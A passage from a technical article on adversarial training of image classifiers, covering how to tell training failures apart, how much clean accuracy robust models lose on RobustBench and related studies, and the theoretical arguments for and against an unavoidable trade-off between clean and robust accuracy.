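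3. Train without validation data. If the zero disappears, it came from validation.
4. Run the training step line by line and print the values. The posted code already tries to print the labels, but Keras normally compiles the step, so the command doesn't show the labels of each batch. fchollet (2020), in *Keras debugging tips*, recommends setting `run_eagerly=True`, which makes it possible to see the actual values.

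A moderate difference between training accuracy and a later evaluation on the same images is not evidence of a fault. A reply to komo in *Different metrics in model.fit and model.predict with the same dataset* points out that Keras computes training metrics before each weight update, so the training average includes predictions made much earlier in the epoch. The later evaluation uses the updated weights.

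### Telling the failures apart

The table applies the same approach to the failures described so far. Invalid numbers, metric faults and scaling errors are worth ruling out first, because the tests for them take seconds and don't require running an attack. More than one row can apply, since a network with catastrophic overfitting usually has masked gradients too. Telling the failures apart still matters for choosing a remedy. *Noise Augmentation Is All You Need*, a study of one-step training, reports that catastrophic and robust overfitting need different kinds of augmentation.

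| Failure | What the curve looks like | Most likely confusion | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers | The loss becomes NaN and stays there; average accuracy sinks slowly, and the next epoch starts near chance level | Collapse | Check the weights for NaN or infinite values right after the change |
| Metric fault | An exact zero or a sudden jump at the same point in every epoch, followed by recovery | A bad last batch | Count the correct predictions on a few batches by hand and compare the result with the metric |
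| Input-scale error | Accuracy is poor from the first batches, or only in validation | Collapse | Print the smallest and largest pixel values where the attack runs and where the model receives them |
| Collapse | Clean and robust accuracy both stay at, or fall to, chance level | Input-scale error | Restart from clean pre-trained weights with light augmentation and an unchanged input pipeline; training should now work |
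| Catastrophic overfitting | Accuracy under the one-step training attack jumps, often together with clean accuracy | Real progress in robustness | Run PGD with at least ten steps on a small batch of training images |
| Robust overfitting | Robust accuracy on test images falls over many epochs, often after a cut in the learning rate, while clean accuracy holds steady or rises | Catastrophic overfitting | Run the same multi-step attack on training and test images; only the test result should have fallen |
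| Gradient masking | Accuracy under PGD looks normal or unusually high | Real robustness | Run Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and see whether it beats PGD |

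## How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

The word "trade-off" stands for three different claims about robust classifiers:

- A robust model has lower clean accuracy than a comparable standard model.
- Training with a larger radius lowers clean accuracy.
- Among robust models, those with higher robust accuracy have lower clean accuracy.

Published results support the claims about standard models and about the radius. The claim about robust models often fails, because a better training recipe can raise both clean and robust accuracy.

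### Clean and robust accuracy often rise together

The most robust models on RobustBench have higher than average accuracy on unaltered images, so more robustness does not always mean less clean accuracy. The table gives mean clean accuracy in percent, based on figures that Bunzel compiled in July 2026. The last column covers the ten models with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Benchmark | All robust models | Ten most robust models |
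|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 87.49 | 93.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.79 | 93.80 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 66.61 | 74.87 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.12 | 77.94 |

Larger networks and extra training data probably explain part of this difference. But changing the training recipe can also raise both clean and robust accuracy in the same network. The changes to ConvNeXt-T's recipe described earlier (clean pre-training, heavy augmentation and more epochs) added 8.4 points of clean accuracy and 11.5 points of robust accuracy.

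Strengthening only the training attack trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with two steps of PGD and again with two steps of APGD, a stronger attack. With APGD, clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.0% and robust accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.5%. Raising the weight β in TRADES has a similar effect.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained an XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10 from random weights and reached 82.84% clean and 39.49% robust accuracy. Adding synthetic images raised robust accuracy to 47.88% but lowered clean accuracy to 80.01%. Starting instead from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet raised both, to 90.06% clean and 56.14% robust.

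Testing a trained model at a higher image resolution can raise clean accuracy, but robust accuracy can rise at one radius and fall at another. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B on images of 224 × 224 pixels and tested it at 288 × 288. Clean accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.7%. Robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.2% at radius 4/255 but fell from 30.4% to 29.8% at 8/255.

Clean and robust accuracy strictly trade off only at the limit where a model cannot be improved on both at once. A model trained with a poor recipe is below that limit, so a better recipe can raise both. A comparison of two published models is therefore weak evidence of where the limit lies.

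### The gap to standard models on RobustBench

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean accuracy of the robust model without the accuracy of a standard one. Bunzel built VanillaBench to supply the missing comparison for 186 RobustBench models. For each, the accuracy gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus a reference accuracy from standard training. The main references are:

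- the best and the median accuracy on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results;
- the best accuracy there up to the year in which the robust model appeared;
- the published accuracy of the same network, or of a related one, after standard training.

The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models are, on average, than each reference. "Exact matches" leaves out comparisons with a related network. The number of models is in brackets.

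| Benchmark | Robust models | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched network | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

The gap in clean accuracy between an adversarially trained model and the best standard model matters to someone who can choose any network. It overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best standard model usually has a different architecture and may have been trained on far more data. On ImageNet, comparing models with the same architecture removes more than half of the gap.

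Accounting for publication year hardly changes the mean gaps, which become 11.92 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 17.76 points on ImageNet. The highest standard accuracies date from 2019 and 2020 for the CIFAR datasets and from 2022 for ImageNet, so most robust models are compared with nearly the same standard accuracy either way.

The averages also combine old and new models, so they overstate how much accuracy a recent robust model loses. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The best standard accuracy rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%, so the difference shrank from 25.0 to 13.7 points.

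Individual gaps vary widely too. The gap between a robust model and its matched network runs from 0.11 to 15.76 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, one robust model scores 20.51 points below its match in clean accuracy, and another scores 0.39 points above.

### Problems with the matched comparison

Of the 184 models with a matched network, 94 are matched with a related network instead of the same one. For example, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16 and used that of WideResNet-40-8, a smaller network from the same family. On CIFAR-10, the exact matches alone give similar averages, so the substitutes don't seem to bias the result much.

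The CIFAR-100 average is less reliable. The most robust model in it, a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its matched network. That implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which appears to come from the wrong dataset, since VanillaBench lists that figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, VanillaBench lists 80.75% for a WideResNet-28-10, which would make the gap 5.6 points.

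If other models share the same reference, the average of 17.47 points is too high. The ten exact matches have a mean gap of 13.96 points, which is a safer estimate, though from a small sample.

Differences between training recipes affect even the exact matches, because the reference accuracies come from papers and public code with different recipes. For ImageNet, Bunzel used torchvision's original weights where available, not its newer weights from improved recipes. The newer recipe used in designing ConvNeXt raised ResNet-50's standard accuracy by almost 3 points, so the choice of weights can noticeably change a gap. An outdated reference could also explain why one robust ImageNet model appears to beat its match.

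VanillaBench's filter for extra training data appears to have failed on ImageNet. The best accuracy is 91.00% with or without it, and comes from CoCa, a model pre-trained on a very large collection of images and captions.

Some figure captions contradict the tables. According to one, no CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although their mean is 87.49%. Another gives 93.58% as the median accuracy of the ten best standard ImageNet models, which is higher than the accuracy of the best one in the tables. The numbers here come from the tables and the main text.

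### The RobustBench leaders

The table lists the most robust model on each benchmark in Bunzel's data, with accuracies in percent and the gap in percentage points. The newest RobustBench entry in the data dates from 2024. All four models come from Amini and colleagues (2024), whose method modifies networks after training.

| Benchmark | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model |
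|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 | 12.2 |

The leading CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attacks has 6.5 points more clean accuracy and 31.2 points more robust accuracy than the 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues. It still misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, nearly thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best standard model.

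The most accurate robust model on this benchmark is only 4.27 points below the best standard model. It combines a robust classifier with a standard one, so its clean accuracy doesn't come from adversarial training alone.

### The same network with and without an attack

Debenedetti and colleagues provide a closer comparison, having trained the same four networks on ImageNet in three ways. They used standard training with the usual recipe of heavy augmentation, standard training with their own light recipe, and adversarial training with the light recipe at radius 4/255. The table shows clean accuracy in percent and separates the drop caused by changing the recipe from the drop caused by adversarial training.

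| Network | Standard, usual recipe | Standard, light recipe | Adversarial, light recipe | Loss from changing the recipe | Loss from adding the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 79.87 | 77.70 | 71.64 | 2.17 | 6.06 |
| XCiT-S12 | 80.53 | 78.96 | 72.34 | 1.57 | 6.62 |
| DeiT-S | 74.61 | 73.38 | 66.80 | 1.23 | 6.58 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 76.84 | 75.74 | 66.16 | 1.10 | 9.58 |

ConvNeXt-T loses 8.23 points of clean accuracy in total, and the recipe accounts for 26% of that loss. The recipe's share is 19% for XCiT-S12, 16% for DeiT-S and 10% for PoolFormer-M12. Most of the loss in each network therefore comes from training on attacked images, but the recipe's effect is large enough to distort a comparison.

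This split depends on the order of the two changes. Adding the attack first, with the usual recipe, lowers XCiT-S12's clean accuracy by 8.85 points, from 80.53% to 71.68%. Switching to the light recipe then raises it by 0.66 points. The usual recipe's heavy augmentation helps the standard version of this network but slightly hurts the adversarial one, so the recipe's contribution can't be given as a single number. DeiT-S and PoolFormer-M12 follow the same pattern, losing 8.31 and 10.96 points under the usual recipe. ConvNeXt-T's adversarial training collapsed under that recipe, so its loss can't be split in this order.

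The standard and adversarial accuracies also seem to come from different sets of images. An accuracy of 79.87% on the 5,000 RobustBench images would mean 3,993.5 correct answers, so the standard figures probably cover all 50,000 validation images. An accuracy near 72% on 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences between ConvNeXt-T, XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S in the last column are too small to rank them.

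The training attack used a single step. A stronger attack might have reduced clean accuracy more, as it did for Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T when they went from one step to two.

The apparent loss also depends on how well the standard model was trained. ConvNeXt-T reaches 82.1% in its original paper, after 300 epochs of training. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T in the table is 10.5 points below that figure, 8.2 points below the standard model trained with the usual recipe, and 6.1 points below the one trained with the light recipe. The 6.1-point gap is the best estimate of the accuracy lost to the attack itself, while the 10.5-point gap is more relevant to someone who would otherwise download the published model.

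Results on two smaller datasets suggest that the loss of clean accuracy varies with the dataset. Debenedetti and colleagues took networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them (continued training them on new data) with and without an attack of radius 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy in percent on Caltech-101 (images of everyday objects) and Oxford Flowers.

| Network and dataset | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Loss |
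|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, Caltech-101 | 90.36 | 87.59 | 2.77 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 86.97 | 81.38 | 5.59 |
| XCiT-S12, Oxford Flowers | 91.65 | 82.86 | 8.79 |
| ResNet-50, Oxford Flowers | 86.28 | 74.51 | 11.77 |

The loss in clean accuracy on Oxford Flowers is at least twice that on Caltech-101 for both networks, perhaps because telling flower species apart depends on finer details. All the runs, including those with standard fine-tuning, started from robust weights. A standard model with ordinary pre-training might be more accurate, which would make the losses larger.

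### What a larger training radius costs

Standard training is the same as adversarial training with a radius of zero, so comparing a standard model with an adversarially trained one gives only two points on the curve of clean accuracy against radius. Debenedetti and colleagues trained three sizes of XCiT on ImageNet at three radii. The table shows each model's clean accuracy in percent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Standard training | 4/255 | 8/255 |
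|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 80.36 | 72.34 | 63.46 |
| XCiT-M12 | 46 | 81.71 | 74.04 | 67.80 |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | 82.65 | 73.76 | 69.24 |

All three networks lost between 7.7 and 8.9 points of clean accuracy at a radius of 4/255, so using a larger network did not avoid the loss. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy by a further 8.9 points for the smallest network and 4.5 for the largest, XCiT-L12. However, the two smaller networks also switched from one attack step to two at the larger radius. Only XCiT-L12 used two steps at both radii, so its 4.5-point loss is the best estimate of the effect of the radius alone.

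Training at a small radius and then fine-tuning at a larger one seems to reduce clean accuracy less. Singh and colleagues took three networks with convolutional stems that had been trained at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. The results are again in percent.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy at 8/255 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 72.6 | 67.5 | 28.2 |
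| ConvNeXt-T | 72.7 | 68.6 | 29.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.3 | 71.7 | 33.2 |

Calculating how much robust accuracy ConvNeXt-B gained from fine-tuning requires its robust accuracy at 8/255 beforehand. The same paper gives 30.4% for a ConvNeXt-B trained only at 4/255, but this is a different checkpoint, trained for 250 epochs and with 75.9% clean accuracy. The fine-tuning started from a 50-epoch checkpoint with 75.3%. If the two were treated as one model, fine-tuning would have lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points.

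The correct loss in clean accuracy is 3.6 points. The gain in robustness is unknown but probably more than 2.8 points, because the 50-epoch version was less robust at 4/255 (54.4% compared with 56.1%) and presumably also at 8/255.

Training at 4/255 already gave most of the robustness at 8/255. The 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B, which never trained at 8/255, has 75.9% clean accuracy and 30.4% robust accuracy at that radius, compared with 69.2% and 28.7% for XCiT-L12 trained at 8/255 from random weights. The networks and recipes differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training radius, but it shows that increasing the radius is not the only way to resist a larger attack.

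Beyond some point, training with a larger radius lowers clean accuracy with little or no gain in robustness. In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn trained a small ResNet-9 on CIFAR-100 at seven radii from 1/255 to 16/255, with both PGD training and TRADES. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew. Robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at a fixed radius of 8/255 rose until the training radius also reached 8/255. After that, it hardly improved with PGD training and fell with TRADES.

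### Which classes lose the most

Some classes can lose much more accuracy than the average. Ahn compared the same ResNet-9 after standard training and after several kinds of adversarial training at 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy in percent, except for the last column, which shows average accuracy under 20-step PGD. The spread is the standard deviation across the 100 classes, in percentage points.

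| Training method | Average | Worst class | Best class | Spread | Robust average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 39 | 91 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 49.6 | 1 | 87 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| PGD with AVmixup | 60.4 | 12 | 91 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| TRADES | 47.7 | 11 | 87 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| TRADES with CFA | 54.1 | 6 | 89 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
| TRADES with FRL | 43.7 | 18 | 81 | 13.7 | 15.9 |

PGD training lowered average clean accuracy by 19.8 points. The best class lost only 4 points, while accuracy in the worst class dropped from 39% to 1%, which is the chance level for 100 classes. (The worst class need not be the same one in each row.)

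CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the measured accuracy of a class at 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the lowest of the 100 measured accuracies tends to be below that class's true accuracy. But sampling error of this size can't explain the rise in the spread from 12.7 to 21.6 points.

Adversarially trained networks recognized chairs about as well as the standard network did, even after training at 16/255. Their accuracy on foxes dropped sharply, to below 20% for PGD training at the larger radii. They did not become robust on foxes either, with robust accuracy below 5% at every training radius.

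Ahn also averaged robust accuracy over CIFAR-100's 20 groups of related classes. Small mammals, people, large carnivores and reptiles had the lowest averages, while outdoor scenes, fruit and vegetables, and flowers had the highest. A class's group is only a rough guide to its robust accuracy. Foxes, for example, belong to the medium-sized mammals, which averaged more than 19%.

According to Ahn, classes that are already hard in standard training lose the most accuracy. Accuracy on foxes fluctuated throughout training even without an attack, while accuracy on chairs rose smoothly. This fits the idea that a small perturbation causes more errors when the network already has trouble separating similar classes, though Ahn doesn't report a correlation across all 100 classes.

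Ahn also blames robust overfitting. One network trained at a radius of 1/255 had more than 80% robust accuracy on its training images of foxes and 0% on test images. But the test attack had a radius of 8/255. If the training accuracy was measured against attacks of 1/255, the stronger test attack could explain the difference instead of overfitting.

These class averages don't show which images account for the loss. If adversarial training causes new errors on 10 of every 100 images but corrects 4 earlier ones, accuracy falls by 6 points, although 14 predictions have switched between right and wrong. Comparing the predictions of a standard and a robust network image by image would show how many errors are new and how many were corrected.

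Some methods try to spread the loss of accuracy more evenly across classes. Fair Robust Learning (FRL) gives more weight and a different margin to classes whose accuracy falls too far behind. With TRADES, it raised accuracy on the worst class from 11% to 18% but lowered average accuracy from 47.7% to 43.7% and average robust accuracy from 19.6% to 15.9%. Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training (CFA) adjusts the perturbation radius and the strength of regularization for each class. Adding it to TRADES raised both averages but lowered accuracy on the worst class from 11% to 6%.

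AVmixup trains on blended images with softened labels. Compared with plain PGD training, it raised average clean accuracy by 10.8 points but lowered robust accuracy by 6.0 points. It also raised accuracy on the worst class from 1% to 12%, although it was not designed for fairness.

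## Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

A trade-off is unavoidable if no classifier can have both the best possible clean accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and computation. The measured losses can't show whether this is true, because they come from particular networks trained on limited data. The split of robust error into natural and boundary error, which Zhang and colleagues used for TRADES, can't show it either, because it holds for every classifier, including a perfect one. The theoretical arguments instead use simplified data for which one can work out the best classifier exactly.

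### Accuracy that depends on fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct data on which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. Each example has a label $y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

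When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless, because its sign matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its sign is wrong only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so it matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

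An attack that can change every feature by up to 0.06 will lower each weak feature by that amount when the image's label is +1. This moves the weak features' average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, so its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The same attack can't change the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

A cleverer combination of the features doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

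$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against ℓ∞ attacks of radius $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$. With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The proof uses the fact that a shift of $2\eta$ gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. An attacked image with label +1 and a strong feature of +1 is therefore statistically identical to an unaltered image with label −1 whose strong feature is wrongly +1. The classifier can be right about these attacked images only as often as it is wrong about these unaltered ones.

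Let $e_1$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered images whose strong feature is right, and $e_2$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

$$\text{clean error} = p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = p\,e_2 + (1-p)\,e_1$$

Multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $p\,e_2 + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,e_1$, which is at least as large as the accuracy under attack because $p$ is at least one half. Since the clean error is at most $\delta$, the accuracy under attack is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$.

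More data can't remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also show that when the weak features are slightly more predictive, standard training produces a linear classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces one that uses only the strong feature.

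### Do natural images fit this description?

The argument applies to photographs only if some images cannot be classified correctly from the features that survive an attack, and fragile features supply the missing information. The attack must also be strong enough to reverse the fragile features.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for this pattern in MNIST, using linear classifiers that tell fives from sevens. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. A standard classifier trained on only the more informative pixels was fairly robust. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts. However, a linear classifier on two digits is already close to the theoretical model, so these results are weak evidence about deep networks on photographs.

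The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the size of the attack. A convolutional network trained on all ten digits reached 99.31% clean accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, it reached 99.36% at radius 0.1 but 97.37% at radius 0.3.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan and colleagues object that people can't see the usual perturbations, so a human observer is both accurate and robust, which shows that such a classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection. They note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may rely on fragile features and lose accuracy without them. That is plausible, but the loss would then be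 a limitation of current networks rather than a property of the data.

### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether images of different classes are close enough for an attack to confuse them. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class under the ℓ∞ distance. The table shows the smallest distances, converted to levels out of 255. Accuracy and robustness would conflict only if two such images were within twice the attack radius of each other, because an attack could then turn both into the same image.

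| Dataset | Twice the radius | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 16 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 2.6 | 46 | 57 |

These figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet merges similar classes into groups, with 118 ImageNet classes in the group "dog". The distances between its groups would also be large enough for the usual radius of 4/255, but they don't measure how far apart images of different dog breeds are.

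If classes are this far apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues construct one that measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and, on CIFAR-10, at least 54 from any other. After an attack of radius 8, it is at most 8 from its own class and at least 46 from the others, so the prediction can't change. The method works whenever the radius is less than half the distance between classes.

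Tsipras and colleagues' data don't meet this condition, because normal distributions extend without limit and the two classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

### Why existence is not enough

The classifier in the proof depends on every possible image of each class, including photographs that nobody has taken. With only the training images, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which can mislabel a new photograph of a cat because the nearest training image may show a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to complete classes but their measurements cover only samples, so together they don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images.

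A sample can also look well separated when the classes overlap. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above. The ℓ∞ distance between two examples is the largest of 10,000 differences, at least one of which is nearly always large. The closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while twice the attack radius is only 0.12. The sample would pass the separation test by a factor of more than 30, even though the trade-off is provable for this distribution. The distances measured on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that the trade-off is absent there.

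The experiments of Yang and colleagues give more evidence about why accuracy falls. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10 at radius 0.031. The robust training accuracies are the robust test accuracies plus the reported gaps between training and test.

| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
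|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.00 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 99.84 | 83.51 | 93.45 | 43.51 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93 | 84.46 | 91.23 | 48.58 |

The PGD-trained network is both accurate and robust on the training images. It loses 10.3 points of clean accuracy compared with standard training, but only on test images. The network can therefore represent a function that is accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, and the difficulty is finding one that also works on new images. Robust overfitting probably widens the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images.

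If poor generalization causes the loss, better generalization should raise both accuracies. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with $\beta = 3$ from 91.85% to 94.10% and the robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 0.9 and 2.4 points. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points, so it recovers only part of the loss there. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the problem is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

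### Robustness can require more images

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a case in which one training image is enough for high clean accuracy but not for robustness. An image of class $y$ has $d$ values with mean $y\theta$ and independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For simplicity, let every entry of $\theta$ be +1 or −1.

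The classifier flips the sign of the negative-class training images, averages all $n$ images to get weights $w$, and predicts the sign of the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Each weight equals the true value $\theta_i$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a new positive image, the score is about $d$ on average, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel.

They don't cancel under attack. As with any linear score, an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so every weight counts in full, including the part that is only noise. When noise dominates, the average size of a weight is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack wipes out the average score unless

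$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

One image is enough for high clean accuracy if $\sigma$ is at most of order $d^{1/4}$. At that maximum noise level, $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, so the number of images needed for robustness grows with $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

For $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the approximate accuracies are:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
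|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The numbers are small because the example is easy, but robust accuracy requires more images as the dimension grows, while clean accuracy still requires only one. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method avoids this. When $\theta$ is random and $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, any method has an expected robust error of at least $\frac{1}{2}(1-1/d)$, about the same as guessing.

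With enough images, the weights approach $\theta$, and the classifier is almost perfect with and without an attack. Unlike the data of Tsipras and colleagues, these data therefore contain no permanent trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The result also explains low robust accuracy better than lost clean accuracy, since nothing in it makes the clean error rise.

### How correct extra data can raise the clean error

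Raghunathan and colleagues explain how adding altered training examples can raise clean error even when a perfect and robust solution exists, the model can represent it, and every altered example has the correct label. The extra examples change how the model generalizes to inputs it hasn't trained on.

In their example, a linear model must learn one weight for each of three inputs. The true weights are (1, 0, 2). Standard training uses a single point, (0, 0, 1), with the target 2. Many weights fit this point, and the learning method returns the smallest, (0, 0, 2). The first weight is wrong by 1 and the others are right.

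Adding the point (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, means the first two weights must add up to 1. The smallest choice is then (0.5, 0.5, 2). This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was right by luck, is now wrong by 0.5.

Whether this helps depends on the inputs the model is later given. If the first two inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the mean squared error drops from 1 to 0.5. If the second input instead has an average square of 10, the error rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$. In this second case, adding a correct data point makes the model worse on ordinary data.

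A general formula separates the benefit from the harm. Let $v$ be the part of the true weights that the extra data reveal, here (0.5, 0.5, 0), and $w$ the part that remains unknown, here (0.5, −0.5, 0). With $\Sigma$ for the matrix of average products of the inputs, the clean error falls by

$$v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

The first term is never negative. In the example, the first term is 2.75 and the second is −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. If the extra data determine every weight, $w$ is zero and the error no longer rises. One more point, (1, −1, 0) with target 1, would be enough to determine them all.

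The extra point in this example differs from the first by more than a small alteration, and the theorem covers linear regression with the smallest possible weights. Raghunathan and colleagues extend the idea to a smooth curve fitted through the steps of a staircase. With few points, the standard curve is a straight line that follows the overall slope. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point forces the curve to flatten at every step, and it then has large errors where training points are rare. A deep network may fill gaps in its training data similarly, but no theorem here shows that it does.

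If the explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where the gap between standard and PGD training narrowed with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a seemingly opposite pattern, in which adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when there were more.

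Both observations could be parts of one curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for a simplified model with weak attacks that the loss in accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. With strong attacks, some loss remained even with infinite data. CIFAR-10 experiments can't show whether the loss would reach zero, because they end at 50,000 labelled images.

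### Robust classifiers may have to be more complex

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), by Nakkiran, places the problem in the choice of classifier. An accurate and robust classifier may exist but be too complex for the family of functions that training searches. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, state Nakkiran's result for linear classifiers on one particular problem as

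$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, a linear classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%.

In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, a little extra complexity can remove such a conflict. Labels and features are all +1 or −1, and each feature matches the label slightly more often than not. If there are 10,000 features and each is right 55% of the time, their sum for a positive image averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is almost always right. An attack of radius 0.2 can lower every feature by 0.2 and the sum by 2,000, which makes the sign almost always wrong.

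Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Each feature averages 0.1 in the direction of the right label, and the attack can move it by 0.2, so every linear classifier has a negative average score under attack. But if the classifier first rounds each feature to +1 or −1, a feature that the attack moved from 1 to 0.8 goes back to 1, and the attack has no effect.

Schmidt and colleagues proposed this model because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. Photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding is unlikely to help as much.

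Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.1, which provides a more direct test of the complexity argument for deep networks.

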